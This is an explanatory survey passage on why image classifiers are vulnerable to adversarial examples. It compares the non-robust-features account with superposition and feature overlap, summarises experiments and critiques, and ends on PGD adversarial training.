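People can see texture, even if they rarely judge by it, but other shortcuts may be too faint or too much like noise for anyone to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that ordinary photographs contain many such patterns and that these also predict the labels of new photographs. In their view, adversarial examples exist largely because a small perturbation can reverse these patterns without a person noticing.

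### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, whose label $y$ is +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta$:

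$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if this second average is negative, meaning an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong label.

Suppose that each of the 150,528 pixel values in a photograph is shifted by an average of 0.1 brightness levels, up or down in a fixed pattern for cats and in the opposite pattern for dogs. Each value also varies independently by about 20 levels, so nobody could see the pattern. Adding up all the values, with signs that match the cat pattern, gives about +15,053 for cats and −15,053 for dogs, with a typical variation of only 7,760. The sign of the sum therefore identifies the animal correctly in about 97% of photographs. An attacker who changes every value by one level can shift the sum by 150,528, ten times its average size. In the terms above, the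 feature's correlation with the label is 0.89, and the worst perturbation turns that into −8.0. Pixels in real photographs don't vary independently, but the example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and easy to reverse.

Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the shape of an ear to this pattern, because both lower the loss.

### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained network, which presumably relies mostly on robust features. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion, until its representation in this network matched that of $x$. They gave the rebuilt image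 the label of $x$. The features that the robust network uses therefore match the label, while any others come mostly from the starting image and so don't predict it. A new network trained on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way was accurate on the original test photographs and fairly robust.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The rebuilt images then looked much like their starting images, as Sabour's feature adversaries do, so most of the rebuilt images' labels seemed wrong. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, with perturbation budgets in brightness levels out of 255.

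| Training | No attack (%) | Budget of 3 (%) | Budget of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training, original images | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the robust network | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 81.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 3.7% to 42.2%, but the network had almost no robustness to the stronger attack. More surprisingly, the network in the last row, which was trained on images with seemingly wrong labels, classified 81.5% of normal photographs correctly.

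### Training on shifted labels

The second experiment isolates the faint patterns by limiting how far each image can change. Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it as that class. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified photographs with their true labels.

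With random targets, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images and 10% for guessing. When the target was always the next class in CIFAR-10's list, accuracy was 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

The lower score is the stronger evidence. Dogs come after deer in CIFAR-10's list of classes, so every training image labelled "dog" shows a deer with a faint perturbation towards "dog". A new network could learn that animals shaped like deer are dogs, or that the faint pattern means "dog". The first rule gives wrong answers on normal photographs, while the second gives right answers only if normal photographs of dogs also contain the pattern. Visible features therefore lower the test score, and a network can do well only by using something that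 the perturbations added and that real photographs also contain. With random targets, visible features are uninformative rather than misleading, so a faint visible trace of the target class could raise the score.

These results also suggest why an adversarial example built for one network often causes errors in others, as happened with 54% of Sabour's altered images. Networks that learn from similar photographs may learn similar non-robust features, and reversing those features would then affect all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. Those that reached higher accuracy were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. But five architectures is a small sample, and any general similarity to ResNet-50 might produce the same trend.

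### Did visible features leak into the perturbations?

In 2019, the online journal Distill published several comments on the experiments, with replies. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new networks might be learning from faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by at most 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages zero before the attack. The attack raises the average to 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A network can learn from this small difference that positive values mean "cat", which is correct for normal photographs.

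With the two labels swapped, every image labelled "cat" is a dog, and the attack only raises the feature from −1 to −0.9. A network that uses this feature learns that negative values mean "cat", so it misclassifies normal photographs.

To measure the leakage, Goh took ten features from a linear classifier whose robustness he could check mathematically, and trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets but only 6.81% with shifted ones, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing. The comparable figure for random targets on CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh cites, which is the ImageNet result. Visible features can therefore account for 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points gained over guessing, or about a quarter. The true share could be larger, since a deep network might find more leaked features than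 a linear classifier. With shifted labels, however, Goh found no leakage and accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of the result.

A later study, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), used only random targets on five collections of small medical images. New networks reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Because of the leakage, some of this accuracy may come from visible features.

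Whether people can see a pattern is also a matter of degree. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that recognisable features emerge from perturbations when the noise is reduced and the incomplete pieces are assembled. Some non-robust features may therefore be meaningful to people but too faint or scattered for them to notice.

Eric Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered a different explanation, in which the second network copies the first by learning from its answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. It can only copy features, and these would not help with untouched photographs unless they were useful there. This answers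 the objection about whether the features are useful, but it doesn't show that they are invisible, because a network could also learn from another's answers that green backgrounds mean frogs. Visible features are an unlikely explanation because the labels were shifted.

### Can these patterns also mislead on ordinary photographs?

Non-robust features might sometimes point to the wrong class even without an adversarial attack. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 of them (10.0%), and only the robust network was right on another 2,140 (4.3%). When they filtered out fine detail from those 2,140 photographs, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

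They conclude that fine patterns caused the ordinary network's errors. This is possible, but they selected the photographs because that network had failed on them, so almost any change to the images could only improve its score. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group and brought in a similar number of new ones. We would also expect this if many of these photographs were close to the border between two classes.

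When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail into photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the ordinary network gave the original wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. If a non-robust pattern did cause the errors, its effect depended on the rest of the image.

### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern that a new network can learn. He trained ten further networks $f_i$ with the same architecture as the network $f$ under attack, starting from different random weights. He then searched for a perturbation that would make $f$ give the target label $t$ while the other ten kept giving the true label $y$:

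$$\min_{x'}\; L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

A pattern that predicts the target class should also affect the other networks, so the second term discourages the search from using it. The table compares these examples with standard ones. The last two columns are for networks trained on perturbed images with shifted labels and tested on normal images.

| Attack and budget | Examples that also fool a new network (%) | Test answers matching true labels (%) | Test answers matching shifted labels (%) |
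|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 levels per pixel value | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, 8 levels per pixel value | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Standard, Euclidean length 2.5 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean length 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

His attack fooled the original network more than 98% of the time, but its examples almost never fooled a new network. A network trained on these examples learned the visible rule, under which deer are "dogs", so it got almost no true labels right. In the first row, the network also followed the visible rule more often than the hidden pattern. Networks can therefore learn from non-robust features even when visible features contradict them, but they do not always rely on them more than on the visible ones.

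Nakkiran also built a task that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand perturbations of up to 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted nearly all of 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to change its answer for almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training images. To fit a few white images labeled "black", it had to change its output sharply between nearby images, which made it vulnerable to small perturbations elsewhere.

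Real datasets also contain wrong labels. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found them in CIFAR and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They identify wrong labels as one cause of adversarial vulnerability, but say that removing them is not enough to make a network robust.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out a problem with the formal definition. Adding a robust, useful feature to a fragile, useless one gives a sum that correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse the correlation. This sum meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, although all its usefulness comes from the robust part. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but note that such a sum would fail the shifted-label test. The perturbation would change only the useless part, so the new network would connect the useful part with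 the wrong class. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the definition alone requires.

They also agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs, meaning flaws of one particular network. They said they had never claimed otherwise, and a footnote in their original paper had allowed for other causes. They argued that fixing the bugs would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks and that a new network learns nothing from them, as we would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

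### How common are the two kinds?

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often a standard attack finds each kind. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights and averaged their outputs. They then measured how much a perturbation changed this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. They divided the result by the usual distance between natural images of the two classes. The score is near 1 if the copies respond as if the image belonged to another class, and near 0 if the perturbation affects only the attacked network.

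On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of the successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 with a budget of 3 levels, 14.5% with 5 levels and 0.2% with 8. Bugs seem to need smaller perturbations, while stronger attacks mostly change features that the copies share. The score does not show that these features come from the photographs, because the copies also share an architecture and might share its flaws.

A second test applied the flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training to adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the true label.

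The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. It reduced the share of low-scoring examples at 3 levels from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the smallest perturbation that changed the shared features stayed the same on average. Sabour and colleagues found that a random, untrained network could be made to imitate a guide image as easily as a trained one, so some vulnerability needs no learned features. Non-robust features therefore explain many adversarial examples, but not all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, the crowding of features into too few dimensions.

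### Do other training methods use the same patterns?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of training, as natural images do. They rebuilt images into two sets, one carrying the robust features of networks trained with labels and the other carrying the non-robust features. On each set they trained encoders by four methods: training with labels, contrastive learning (which matches altered copies of an image), masked-image training (which predicts hidden patches), and diffusion (which removes noise). They trained a linear probe on each encoder and divided the probe's accuracy by that of a probe on an encoder trained on the original images.

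On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1% of the original accuracy under every training method, while non-robust features kept as little as 30.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet photographs, robust features kept 88.0% when training used labels and 86.1% when it used diffusion, while non-robust features kept 64.5% and 14.1%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

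The design of the test may explain part of this drop. An image rebuilt from non-robust features still mostly shows its starting image, whose content is unrelated to the new label. Contrastive, masked-image and diffusion training use no labels, so the encoder learns mainly from this visible content and gains little by keeping a much fainter pattern that stands out only when labels are used. The result shows that these methods do not learn the pattern without labels, but the pattern may still predict labels.

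Their attack results avoid this problem. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. This suggests that the fragile patterns a network uses depend more on its training method than on its architecture.

Networks trained with different methods may still rely on some of the same patterns. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains a generator to disrupt the features of DINO and of MAE, a masked-image encoder, and reports that its perturbations transfer well to networks with varied architectures. This is consistent with the poor transfer of ordinary attacks, because the generator was built for transfer.

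### Are the patterns in the data or in the training?

A calculation based on the Gaussian case that Ilyas and colleagues analyse shows how large and small cues can both matter. Suppose a large cue averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and an independent small cue averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The large cue alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and the small one 98%. The most accurate classifier weights each cue by its mean divided by its variance (1 for the large cue and 40 for the small one) and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each cue by 0.2 reduces that accuracy to about 8%, while a classifier that uses only the large cue is still right 79% of the time.

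The small cue is present in the data, and more data would not make it less predictive. The classifier depends on it because the ordinary training objective rewards accuracy and does not penalise fragility. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one.

Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, to test networks trained on images rebuilt as in the first experiment, and found little robustness. With a budget of 4 levels, one network trained with labels kept 12.4% accuracy, and a contrastive encoder kept 0.2%. They take this as a sign that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust, and that the model has weaknesses of its own.

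Crawford and colleagues explain the failure differently. With a budget of 8 levels, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on their network scored as bugs, so the network had mostly gone back to using non-robust features. When they rebuilt images from this network's features, the images looked like those rebuilt from an ordinary network's features. Crawford and colleagues suggest that a robust feature can consist of many fragile ones, and that ordinary training on the rebuilt images learns the fragile parts separately. If so, no set of images can guarantee that a network uses only robust features, because training still determines how the network combines what the images contain.

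## Can the way features share dimensions make a representation fragile?

Non-robust features are patterns in the images themselves, but a representation may also be fragile because of how it stores features, even if every feature is a reliable guide to the label. Encoders seem to use superposition, which means they store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they stored more features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks this explains.

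### How small overlaps add up

If a representation is a sum of features, $r = \sum_i z_i d_i$, with directions $d_i$ of length 1, then reading feature $j$ with a dot product gives

$$d_j \cdot r = z_j + \sum_{i \neq j} z_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The second term is interference. In an ordinary photograph most of the strengths $z_i$ are zero, so only a few features contribute to the interference, and their effects partly cancel. A network can also subtract a small constant from each reading to remove the remainder.

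An attacker can activate features in combinations that photographs never contain. Suppose the attacker can change each feature's strength by at most 0.05. Changing feature $j$ directly moves its reading by only 0.05. But two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, so raising or lowering 500 other features, each according to the sign of its overlap with feature $j$, moves the reading by another 500 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 1. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about how tiny changes to pixels add up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Gorton and Lewis, adds that the errors can grow from layer to layer, because each layer's unwanted activations are part of the next layer's input.

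### The best attack on a linear network

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attack exploits this best. Their network is linear. Each input $x_i$ adds $x_i d_i$ to the representation, and the score of class $c$ is $s_c = w_c \cdot r$. An attacker who wants to turn class A into class B adds $\delta_i$ to each input, which changes the gap between the two scores by

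$$\Delta(s_B - s_A) = \sum_i \delta_i\,\big[\,d_i \cdot (w_B - w_A)\,\big]$$

For a perturbation of fixed length, this sum is largest when the $\delta_i$ are proportional to the numbers in brackets:

$$\delta_i \propto d_i \cdot (w_B - w_A)$$

The attacker should therefore change each input in proportion to how well its direction aligns with the difference between the target and source classes. If the directions overlap, the attacker should also change inputs unrelated to either class.

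Suppose four classes share two dimensions. Each class has one input, which is the evidence for it, and the network reads each class along the same direction in which it stores that evidence. The direction for class 2 minus the direction for class 1 is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the best perturbation of length 0.1 for turning class 1 into class 2 changes every input by 0.05.

| Class | Direction | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
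|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.40 | +0.05 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The network now scores classes 1 and 2 equally, although the evidence is still stronger for class 1, by 0.55 to 0.45. A slightly larger step makes it predict class 2. Half of the effect comes from the inputs for classes 3 and 4.

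If each class had its own dimension, the scores would equal the evidence, and changing the inputs for classes 3 and 4 would not help the attacker. To tie the scores, the attacker would have to lower the first input by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.141. The evidence would then also be tied, at 0.5 each, so the network would not be making a mistake.

The attacker's advantage grows as more directions share the same dimensions. When $k$ directions spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, and the source and target are at right angles, the attacker can close a given gap with a perturbation shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{k/m}$, which is 1.41 in the example. For 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the dictionary that Fel and colleagues learned for DINOv2, the factor would be about 6.5. Real attackers would gain less, because they change pixels and cannot set thousands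 of features one by one.

### Tests on artificial data

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task like the one in the example. Each input is evidence for one class, most inputs are zero, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the inputs into $m$ numbers and computes $k$ class scores from them. Because the researchers could work out the correct label for any perturbed input, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

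They searched for attacks with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the size limit after each one. The perturbations it found had an average cosine similarity with the predicted direction of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine similarity of about zero. Some of this agreement is expected, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the gap between two scores and the search follows gradients. In the largest network, an attack that uses no gradients had a lower cosine similarity of 0.55.

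Changing the amount of overlap is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attacks at each budget succeeded. The next table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 as the number of classes per dimension rises.

| Network | 1 class per dimension (%) | 2 classes per dimension (%) | 3 classes per dimension (%) | 4 classes per dimension (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
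| With 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| With 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The number of classes alone cannot explain the drop, because 87.2% remained with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes did not affect its inputs, as the formula predicts for an overlap of zero.

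All the evidence in this task is genuine, and a network with enough dimensions can use it without becoming vulnerable. The narrower networks must therefore be vulnerable because of how they store the evidence.

### Why an attack can work on a second network

The formula contains only dot products, so rotating all the directions together leaves the best attack unchanged. Two networks that arrange their features in the same way should therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks, even if all the numbers in their representations differ.

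The arrangement a network learns depends on which features tend to occur together. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to represent seven classes in two dimensions, using three kinds of data. When all inputs were independent, the arrangement varied from one random seed to the next, and attacks built for one network worked on another 5% of the time. When the inputs came in pairs that were active together, the networks put the members of each pair at right angles, and 33% of attacks transferred. When each class was often active along with its neighbours in a ring, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

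Two networks can both store three classes in two dimensions but arrange them differently. Suppose that in both networks classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If class 3 points along (0.71, 0.71) in the first network, it overlaps equally with the other two classes, so the best attack leaves class 3's input unchanged. If it points along (0.71, −0.71) in the second, the best attack lowers class 3's input by 1.41 times as much as class 1's. A perturbation designed for one network would therefore be poorly suited to the other.

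### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

To see whether image classifiers show the same structure, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with the representation squeezed through a last layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 numbers. For each successful attack, they compared a predicted profile with an observed one. The predicted profile is the overlap of each class's direction with $w_B - w_A$, calculated from the classifier's weights alone. The observed profile is how strongly the pixel changes push each class's score, estimated from gradients. They left out the source and target classes, which would match by construction. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, the perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as predicted.

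The table gives the average correlation between the two profiles for attacks with a budget of 2 brightness levels. It also includes a ResNet-50, which the researchers trained as a check because the narrowest transformers were inaccurate even without an attack.

| Numbers in last layer | Transformer, no attack (%) | Transformer, under attack (%) | Transformer, profile correlation | ResNet-50, no attack (%) | ResNet-50, profile correlation |
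|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 0.89 | 94.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 0.81 | 96.6 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 0.59 | 96.3 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 0.16 | 97.2 | 0.33 |

The ResNet-50 showed the same trend while losing less than three points of accuracy, so poor accuracy does not explain the trend. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the transformers' correlation fell less steeply, from 0.61 with 20 numbers to 0.34 with 100.

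The correlation is low in the widest CIFAR-10 networks partly because their classes are almost evenly spaced, which leaves little effect to predict. The average overlap in the widest transformer was 0.12, close to the 0.11 for ten directions spaced as evenly as possible. When classes are evenly spaced, each remaining class overlaps equally with the source and the target, so the predicted effect on it is zero.

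The case is weakest on accuracy under attack, which rose only from 11.5% to 13.8% as the layer widened. Removing most of the overlap between classes therefore did almost nothing to protect the transformer. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range, so Stevinson and colleagues instead use the figures to argue that adversarial vulnerability is not simply a sign of too little capacity. Both conclusions can be true. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, or the network may have other weaknesses that an attacker can use. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability and accept that it is not necessary.

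Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, also tends to narrow a network's representation, even without a narrow layer. In transformers whose representation had 384 numbers, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variation from 29 to 6. The profile correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79, which shows that the attacks took on the predicted structure but not that they became easier.

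Networks trained from different seeds arranged the CIFAR-10 classes similarly, with cats near dogs, for example. That could help explain why attacks transfer between image classifiers. But the pattern disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on 14 million other photographs. This network made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, and its classes were evenly spaced in an order that changed from seed to seed. The similar arrangements seem to reflect which classes a network confuses, so they may be a poor explanation for why attacks transfer between very accurate networks.

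### Features without class names

Researchers can read class directions from a classifier's weights, but most features in a representation are not labeled this way. Gorton and Lewis started with small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The less often each feature was active, the more features a network stored and the more vulnerable it was to attack. When the attacks were calculated directly from the weights, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

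In one exception, vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in pairs with opposite directions, probably because raising one feature in a pair pushes the reading of the other below zero, and these networks replace negative readings with zero. Fragility therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real network, so they tested whether it differed between ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different levels of robustness. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately with the same number of active features. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But the robust networks' activations may instead vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier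 to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

They also counted active features in the last block of ResNet-18. An ordinary photograph activated 126 on average, one altered by a single gradient step activated 128, and one altered by a many-step attack activated 351. An attack that works through interference should activate many unrelated features, so the increase fits the theory. But the count alone is weak evidence, because a sparse autoencoder may need extra features to reconstruct any vector unlike those it was trained on.

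In a preliminary test on a version of CLIP, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations, one layer at a time, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. They used images that CLIP had classified correctly until an attack altered them. With the reconstruction, CLIP still misclassified 98 to 99% of the altered images at three of the four layers reported, and 89% at the last. The autoencoder's features therefore capture most of the disturbance.

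### Other geometric explanations

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) traces vulnerability to the weights of individual layers. A layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Suppose the squares of these amounts add up to 100. A layer that stretches 100 directions equally stretches each by a factor of 1, but a layer that stretches only four equally stretches each by a factor of 5, so a perturbation along any of those four grows fivefold. Networks that are easy to compress often have such weights, and the researchers found that making networks more compressible made them more vulnerable. The superposition study, which shares two authors with this paper (Barsbey and Birdal), presents its account as a refinement of this one. A layer's stretching determines how strongly it can amplify a perturbation,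 and the arrangement of the features determines which classes the amplified perturbation affects.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the images instead of the representation. They started from random noise and used gradient steps to collect many images that a network assigned to one class with at least 90% confidence. They then estimated how many dimensions these images spread over:

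$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the $j$-th of their main directions. The formula gives about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, but only about 10 for real photographs of one class. If a class region fills nearly all of image space, every photograph of something else is close to it, so a small perturbation can move the photograph into the region. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust.

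That correlation may be less informative than it looks. Random noise already spreads over all 3,072 dimensions, so a network that classifies noise as a cat after slight changes will score close to 3,072, regardless of the shape of the region it classifies as cat. A robust network requires larger changes, which replace more of the noise. The measure may therefore partly reflect how much an image has to change before the network calls it a cat. Superposition could still be one reason why so many meaningless images get a confident label.

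In Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, "geometry" means the distances between whole images' representations. They train a network one layer at a time and add a term to the loss,

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right|$$

where $d_F$ measures the distances between images of different classes, $d_B$ measures those between images of the same class, and $\alpha$ is a target slightly above 1. On handwritten digits and small greyscale photographs, the resulting networks kept more of their accuracy under attack than networks trained in the usual way. But the attacks were random noise and the single-step fast gradient sign method. A single step also had almost no effect on the feature count in Gorton and Lewis's last block, where repeated steps nearly tripled it, so resistance to one step says little about stronger attacks. Ren and colleagues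 also control distances between images without measuring how features overlap, and their results neither support nor contradict the superposition account.

### Overlap or non-robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to patterns in the images. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the label. The two accounts therefore predict different results when the representation changes but the images stay the same.

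If overlap between features makes a network fragile, giving the features more dimensions should make it more robust. Doing so removed the vulnerability completely in the artificial task but had almost no effect in the vision transformers. The vision transformer result is evidence against overlap between classes as the main cause in those networks. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, because only the last layer became wider.

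Researchers could also test the superposition account by training two networks on the same photographs, with the class directions fixed in a different arrangement in each. If the account is right, few attacks that work on one network should work on the other. If both networks instead depend on the same faint patterns in the photographs, most attacks should work on both. Testing whether attacks transfer between ordinary networks can't distinguish these explanations, because networks trained on the same images may share both the patterns and the arrangement.

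The shifted-label experiment, in which a network learned useful rules from perturbed and relabelled images, is also less decisive than it seems. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations are overlapping mixtures of useful features. In the four-class example, the attack on class 1 raises real evidence for class 2, so a new network could learn something true from it, though the accompanying changes to classes 3 and 4 would only mislead it. Superposition may explain Nakkiran's adversarial examples better than non-robust features do. Those examples fooled one network but taught a new one nothing useful, as we would expect if they exploited overlaps peculiar to the first network.

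Both causes may operate together. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used Gorton and Lewis's small networks but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70, treated as non-robust, by 0.2. Networks trained on perturbed inputs dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested, leaving fewer features to pack together. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels. On this view, training against perturbations reduces superposition because it removes non-robust features.

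However, the result depends on how Elimadi built the data. At the highest sparsity, the perturbation budget is about 0.9, while a small feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can completely overwhelm any small feature. The networks also reconstruct their inputs instead of predicting labels, so Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature, which depends on labels, does not strictly apply to them.

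## What does training against perturbations change in a representation?

Adversarial training removes the reward that ordinary training gives a network for using fragile patterns. Before each weight update, an attack perturbs the training images to raise the loss as much as possible within a set limit on the size of the perturbation. The network then learns from the perturbed images with their correct labels. A pattern that the attack can reverse indicates the wrong label, so relying on it raises the loss.

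### The attack inside the training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\Delta$ for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent:

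$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, the budget was 8 brightness levels, and the attack took seven steps of 2 levels each. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, say 105, and computes the gradient of the loss. If a higher value would raise the loss, the pixel moves to 107. Another such step takes it to 109, which is outside the budget, so the projection $\Pi$ sets it back to 108. All pixels move at the same time, and the attack recomputes the gradient after every step. After the seventh step, training updates the weights as usual, but with the perturbed image in place of the original.

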